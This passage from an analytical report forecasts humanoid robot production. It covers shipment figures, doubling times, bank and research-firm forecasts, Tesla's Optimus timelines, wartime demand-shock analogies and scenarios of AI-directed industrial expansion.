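The starting figure is uncertain, but it affects the dates in the table much less than the doubling time does. Counts for the first half of 2026 differ widely, and TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC that imply about 24,000. If the true figure for 2026 were 75,000 instead of 50,000, the dates would come only three and a half to seven months sooner. Changing the doubling time from 6 months to 12 makes the date nearly four years later.

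Growth in humanoid output from 16,000 robots in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026 corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months. Later doublings could take more than 12 months. The doubling time of Waymo's fleet rose from nine months to 22, even though its cars already worked. If humanoid output doubled every 22 months, it would take 14 years to grow from 50,000 robots a year to 10 million.

### Two dates that every forecast needs

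Robots will become widespread only once they can do a job well enough to be worth buying and factories can build them in large numbers. A forecast has to estimate when each will happen.

Experts disagree most about when robots will be capable enough. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects the turning point in 2027 or 2028, according to Eastmoney's *摩根士丹利发布最新人形机器人调查* (2026). Rodney Brooks does not expect profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity until after 2035. If output doubled every year, it would pass 10 million robots in 2034. At that rate, buyers would wait years for enough robots if Wang is right, but if Brooks is right, manufacturers could build robots in large numbers before they were capable enough to be useful.

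Robots become able to do different jobs at different times. They already load tablet testers with few failures, but they may not be able to wire a car for many more years. Ideally, a forecaster would estimate a date for each kind of job, then add up how much work robots could do by a given date.

Companies can make robots widespread sooner by increasing production before the robots can do most jobs. Suppose robots gain that ability in 2030. If companies make 50,000 robots a year until then and double output every year afterwards, annual output passes 10 million in 2038. If they start doubling now, it passes 10 million in 2034.

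Robots built before they can do useful work may stand idle. If makers doubled their output every year from 2026, they would have built 1.55 million robots by the end of 2030. At about $34,000 each, the average price implied by Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2030, these would have cost buyers more than $50 billion. A software update could make many of them useful if they lacked only a good enough control policy. If they also lacked touch sensors or durable hands, their owners would have to refit or scrap them.

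A cheaper way to prepare is to expand the supply of parts without building the robots. Wallstreetcn's *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段！* (2026) reports that Leaderdrive, a Chinese maker of strain wave reducers, raised its capacity from 50,000 a month in early 2026 to about 70,000 by June, and planned to reach 100,000 to 120,000 by the end of the year. Hengli Hydraulic wanted its plant in Mexico to be able to supply screws for about 100,000 robots by then, twice the number of humanoids likely to be built worldwide in 2026. If demand for humanoids falls short, these companies can sell the parts to other industries, though probably at lower prices.

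### Who buys humanoids now

According to *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026), mass production of humanoid robots in China already exceeds proven demand. Li considers it still unproven whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to make production on that scale profitable.

*China can build humanoids at scale* (Chan, 2026) describes Matrix Robotics of Shanghai, which has about 1,000 orders from customers including coffee chains and hotels. The company had built only a few hundred robots by June but said it could deliver 5,000 in 2026 if enough orders came in. China had more than 140 humanoid makers and 330 models in 2025, and worldwide output that year was equivalent to fewer than 50 robots per Chinese model. The Chinese government has publicly warned of a bubble.

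Most buyers don't use humanoids to replace workers. The 2025 figures below come from Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026).

| Use | Share of sales revenue, 2025 | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 26% | Over 60%, together with data and research |
| Data production and research | 22% | Included above |
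| Service and guidance | 15% | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 17% | 13% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 6% | 5% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because a robot that lifts crates usually costs more than a small one that dances. Counterpoint reports that manufacturing's share of shipments rose, so the drop from 17% to 13% doesn't mean that manufacturers lost interest. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) similarly puts more than 85% of 2025 deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

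TechNode (2026) reports a very different split, in which more than 70% of the 19,100 robots in one half-year count were for industrial or commercial use. "Commercial" may well include shops, exhibitions and paid performances, so the figure is weak evidence of factory work.

Robots with limited abilities can still be a good business in entertainment. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026) describes Ai Lin, a livestreamer in Hangzhou who bought a humanoid for $30,000 and rents it out for about $443 a day. At that rate, about 68 days of rentals would cover the purchase price, not counting transport and staff. Ai calls today's robots "basically oversized toys" because they can't operate on their own.

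This demand explains how shipments could triple in a year while few robots did useful work, but it may not last. Demand from exhibitions and weddings is limited. Laboratories buy robots to collect data because they expect to sell capable ones later, so they would probably buy fewer if progress stalled. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 came mostly from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

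In an earlier forecast, from January 2026, Counterpoint expected more than 100,000 humanoids in total by 2027, with 72% of yearly installations in logistics, manufacturing and the car industry, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Shipments are on course to beat that total easily, but only 18% went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. Checking the forecast against the total alone would therefore overstate how quickly robots are reaching factories.

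### Epoch AI's demand shock

Denain and Rivière ask how many robots the world could be making three years after robots become capable. They do not try to predict when that will happen. They assume that it happens at the end of 2027, that demand becomes practically unlimited, and that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion.

They begin with earlier cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The last column below shows yearly growth after the shock divided by yearly growth before it.

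| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

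Denain and Rivière assume that the shock multiplies annual growth by 1.4 to 2.2, a range that leaves out the rubber and drone cases. They assume that before the shock, growth in humanoid output slows to a doubling every nine months (2.52× a year), and that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. With the shock, growth is between 2.52 × 1.4 ≈ 3.5× and 2.52 × 2.2 ≈ 5.5× a year. After three years at that rate, output would be roughly 9 to 34 million robots a year, close to their published range of 10 to 30 million.

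The closest match to humanoid robots is the US tank industry, where output was already growing 2.57× a year before the shock. If humanoid output grew 4.47× a year, as tank output later did, it would reach about 18 million a year. If its growth instead accelerated by a factor of 1.2, as it did for drones, output would reach about 5 million a year.

Denain and Rivière also estimate output from the limits on factories and parts, because the wartime comparison can't show whether these would be ready. Building new factories would take much of 2028, and suppliers would need time to expand production of precision reducers. That leaves about two years of fast growth.

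| Output of humanoids at the end of 2030, per year | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer supply expands quickly and factories open on time |
| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

The lower estimate is more convincing than the wartime range because it accounts for specific obstacles. Under that estimate, robots would still be far from widespread. If 3 million humanoids were in use at the end of 2030, and each worked as fast as a person for 6,000 hours a year, they would do the work of 9 million people, less than half a per cent of the world's physical work.

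Denain and Rivière attach no probability to the shock itself, which is the weakest part of their argument. Governments at war place huge orders and can force car companies to build tanks, but factory owners can wait to buy robots, and many say they will. If robots can do only some jobs by the end of 2027, demand will grow more gradually than in any of the wartime cases.

### A billion robots a year from car plants

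Todd considers a much larger expansion, in which car companies convert their plants to make robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same mass would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes that conversion is 50% efficient and rounds the result to a billion robots a year, a rate that production might reach in under five years.

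Mass is a doubtful measure of how many robots a car plant could make, because much of a car's weight is pressed steel and glass, while a humanoid has far more precision joints for its size. Using floor space instead, Denain and Rivière estimate that a plant could make about nine humanoids in the space it needs for ten cars. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would end car production and yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. That may be too low, because a humanoid takes up less room than a car. But a billion robots would also need about 1,300 times the current output of precision reducers, which car plants don't make.

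Without conversion, Todd expects the expansion to take much longer. If production doubles every year, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that the precedent of the Second World War could support Todd's five-year timeline. In his scenario, governments believe that humanoids will decide a war. He guessed that humanoid output might then grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

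His own wartime example points to a slower expansion. By his account, American combat aircraft production grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. If humanoid output grew tenfold in each of two years, from 50,000 to 5 million, and then doubled each year, it would take nearly ten years in total to reach a billion. Todd also replied that wartime industry never sustained tenfold growth for five years.

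A commenter on Todd's essay thinks even this is too optimistic. The commenter argues that the usual bottleneck is the flow of materials and parts through several layers of suppliers, and that robots with many precise joints would take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. The point about suppliers is sound, but 20 years looks too long, because several companies already have assembly lines for humanoids.

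### When robots build robots

Kokotajlo's second scenario adds superintelligent AI that directs the whole expansion. He guesses that output could then reach a billion a year within about a year. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the group Forethought, examine how such growth might work. They describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras and giving each person advice. Better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold.
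2. Robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories.
3. Very small machines build almost anything, and build it faster because small things take less time to make.

The main feedback loop begins in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate its initial speed in two ways. The first compares the value of factories and machines with the value they add each year:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

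American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of capital, so it could reproduce that capital in roughly two years if it made nothing else. Some forecasters expect better management by AI to shorten that to a year or less.

Their other method estimates how long a robot takes to earn the cost of another robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three shifts a day and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for another in five months. They lengthen this estimate to between one and two years because building new factories quickly would raise the cost, then shorten it because AI would replace expensive engineers.

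Their main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but an appendix ends with "a few years". That difference matters because they expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. If the doubling time starts at *d* years and halves after every *n* doublings, the total time approaches

*nd* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2*nd*

With *n* = 3, growth becomes almost instantaneous within six years if *d* = 1, and within 18 years if *d* = 3. The formula must eventually fail, since nothing can double infinitely fast. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a minimum doubling time of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

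### Would robot labour speed up production?

These forecasts differ in their assumptions about how much faster industry could grow with robot workers. Denain and Rivière mostly leave aside the possibility of robots building robots, while the explosive industrial growth that Davidson and Hadshar describe depends on it.

Extra workers would not help humanoid production much at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need at most about 120,000 workers. At the same ratio, making a billion a year would take 12 million people, less than 4% of today's manufacturing workforce. Suppliers would need many more workers, but people could fill most of those jobs too. Todd agrees that a robot workforce might have little effect early on, for the same reason.

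Robots could help more by building factories, power lines and machine tools around the clock. A plant that takes two years to build in America might then take much less time. But robots could do little to shorten the endurance tests that new parts need.

Davidson and Hadshar's payback method also gives much slower growth with today's robots. Suppose a $100,000 robot works two shifts a day at half a person's pace. It does $40,000 of work a year, enough to pay for 0.4 of a new robot. If a fifth of the robots wear out each year, the stock grows by 20% a year and doubles in nearly four years. If a third wear out, the stock grows by only 7% a year and takes about ten years to double.

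If the same robot cost $10,000, its work could pay for four copies a year, so a large fall in cost could make the loop very fast. The loop also requires robots that can make gearboxes and motors, whereas most humanoids in factories today load and carry. An industrial explosion is therefore possible at a later stage, but it is a poor basis for forecasting the next few years.

### Forecasts from banks and research firms

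Banks and research firms usually forecast sales without assuming a sudden breakthrough. Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026, about 100,000 in 2027 and 446,000 in 2030. The 2030 forecast excludes prototypes, trial units and robots that companies build for themselves, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Even if it covered the United States, it would not count the thousands of robots that Tesla plans for its own training academy.

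Omdia forecasts about 2.6 million humanoid robots a year by 2035, according to China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Deutsche Bank's headline forecast is 7 million in 2050, according to Wallstreetcn. The table shows the doubling time each forecast implies from a baseline of 50,000 in 2026, or 60,000 for the forecast TechNode reports.

| Forecast | Humanoids per year | Implied doubling time |
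|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 1.2 million in 2030 | 10 months |
| IDC | Over 510,000 in 2030 | 14 months |
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 446,000 in 2030 | 15 months |
| Forecast reported by TechNode | 500,000 in 2030 | 16 months |
| Omdia | 2.6 million in 2035 | 19 months |
| Deutsche Bank | 7 million in 2050 | 40 months |

All of these forecasts put growth below the recent trend, and none reaches 10 million a year. Three are close to half a million for 2030, but their agreement is weak evidence because the forecasters use similar shipment data and talk to many of the same companies.

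Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026 rose from 14,000 at the start of the year to 28,000, and then to 50,000 by June. Since the firm more than tripled its forecast for the current year within six months, it can't forecast 2030 precisely.

Morgan Stanley's forecast of which robots will sell is more useful for judging factory work. Wallstreetcn reports that the bank expects half-size robots, such as Unitree's G1, to make up about 70% of shipments in 2026, mainly for uses such as entertainment and data collection. The bank expects full-size robots to rise to half of shipments in 2027 and about 70% in 2028. That would mean about 15,000 full-size robots in 2026 and 50,000 in 2027. If the full-size share doesn't rise, most of the growth in shipments will be in robots that don't do factory work.

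Buyers are becoming more demanding. Morgan Stanley surveyed 94 executives in Chinese manufacturing, industry and services, and Eastmoney reports these results:

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May adopt humanoids within three years | 62% | 64% |
| Potential adopters satisfied with current performance | 23% | 18% |
| Humanoids make economic sense only below 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) | 53% | 72% |
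| Return on investment is a priority | 64% | 80% |

With 94 answers, a change of two or five percentage points could easily be chance, but the change in acceptable price is probably real. The executives' expected adoption dates were also about a year later than in the previous survey, so adoption was no closer than a year earlier. They want a robot to pay for itself in 26 months on average, but a Digit 5 working at half a person's pace would take about 44 months, even at 120 hours a week.

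Webindia123's *China's humanoid robot investment set to accelerate* (2026) reports that in late November Morgan Stanley still expected the first commercial use of humanoid robots in selected tasks in 2027, and widespread adoption some time later. That is a sensible reading of the survey, though a bank that sells investment research has an interest in a growing market.

Forecasting sites offer a check from people with less at stake. Denain and Rivière released a set of robotics questions with Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts that anyone can later compare with the outcome. The questions have to define their terms carefully because, for example, whether shipments exceeded 25,000 in the first half of 2026 depends on whose count is used. Questions about ability, such as when a robot will first work for a month on a car assembly line with fewer than one intervention a day, would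 be more useful than questions about shipments.

### Tesla's dates for Optimus

Musk has given dates for Optimus since before Tesla had a walking prototype, and they have repeatedly slipped.

| When Musk spoke | What he expected |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Production of the first version might start in 2023 |
| April 2024 | Tesla might sell robots to others by the end of 2025 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built in 2025, and deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 |
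| January 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 |

In April 2024, Tesla's target for starting sales to outside customers was 20 months away. In October 2026, it was still about 14 months away. The wait shortened by only six months in two and a half years, and at that rate deliveries would begin in 2032. That is probably too pessimistic, because Tesla now has a production line and the target stayed at the end of 2027 throughout 2026. China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026) already gave that date in June.

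The latest schedule still depends on unfinished work. 胡 reports that, besides the hardware changes, the AI needs a lot more work before the robot is useful for open-ended tasks. Musk expects Tesla to solve these problems around the end of 2027, just when deliveries are supposed to start. Tesla is therefore building its production line before the robot is ready, and a delay in either the hands or the software would leave the company with an expensive line and few outside customers.

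Tesla's production target is even more ambitious than its delivery date. If the Fremont line reached its planned rate of a million humanoids a year by the end of 2027, it would be making five times as many as Denain and Rivière's scenario has for the whole world at that point. The target deserves little weight until Tesla publishes how many robots it has built.

### Learned policies on ordinary arms

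Robots with learned policies could become common in factories without many humanoids. Factories already install about 600,000 industrial robots a year. If a tenth of those ran learned policies, factories would add 60,000 such robots a year, more than the number of humanoids expected to be made in 2026.

Scaling up robot arms depends much less on when mass production starts. Arm output is already 600,000 a year and needs only about four doublings to reach 10 million. It currently doubles about every eight years, but Denain and Rivière estimate that a demand shock could cut that to 10 to 16 months. At that pace, arms would reach 10 million a year in 3.4 to 5.4 years, sooner than humanoids that start from 50,000 a year and double every nine months.

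Factory owners could also convert the arms they already have to run learned policies, although most of those arms are already in use for other tasks. Each arm would need cameras and a computer, and many older controllers can't accept new commands many times a second. Converting 2% of the 5 million robots in use would still give 100,000 machines with learned policies.

Some buyers already prefer other kinds of robot to humanoids. State Grid, China's largest electricity network company, ordered 3,000 two-armed robots and 5,000 quadrupeds but only 500 humanoids, according to Wallstreetcn. IDC expects the market for wheeled humanoids to grow faster than the market for full-size legged ones. It also reports that over 80% of users plan to use robots for handling, picking, stacking pallets and loading machines within three years. An arm on a fixed stand or a wheeled base could do much of that work.

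Warehouses may also take this route. Amazon, which mainly uses arms and wheeled carriers, is running a learned model with 62 billion parameters on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

Robot arms still need the same ability as humanoids. Siemens used two ordinary arms in its bag-packing trial, and legs would not have prevented the failures. A fixed arm also needs someone to bring it parts, and each installation takes engineering time. A humanoid or wheeled robot can move between stations, so it is more useful in plants where the work changes during the day.

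If robot arms take over many of the loading and packing jobs before humanoids do, humanoid sales could fall short of expectations even while learned policies spread quickly. Forecasts that count only humanoids would miss that spread.
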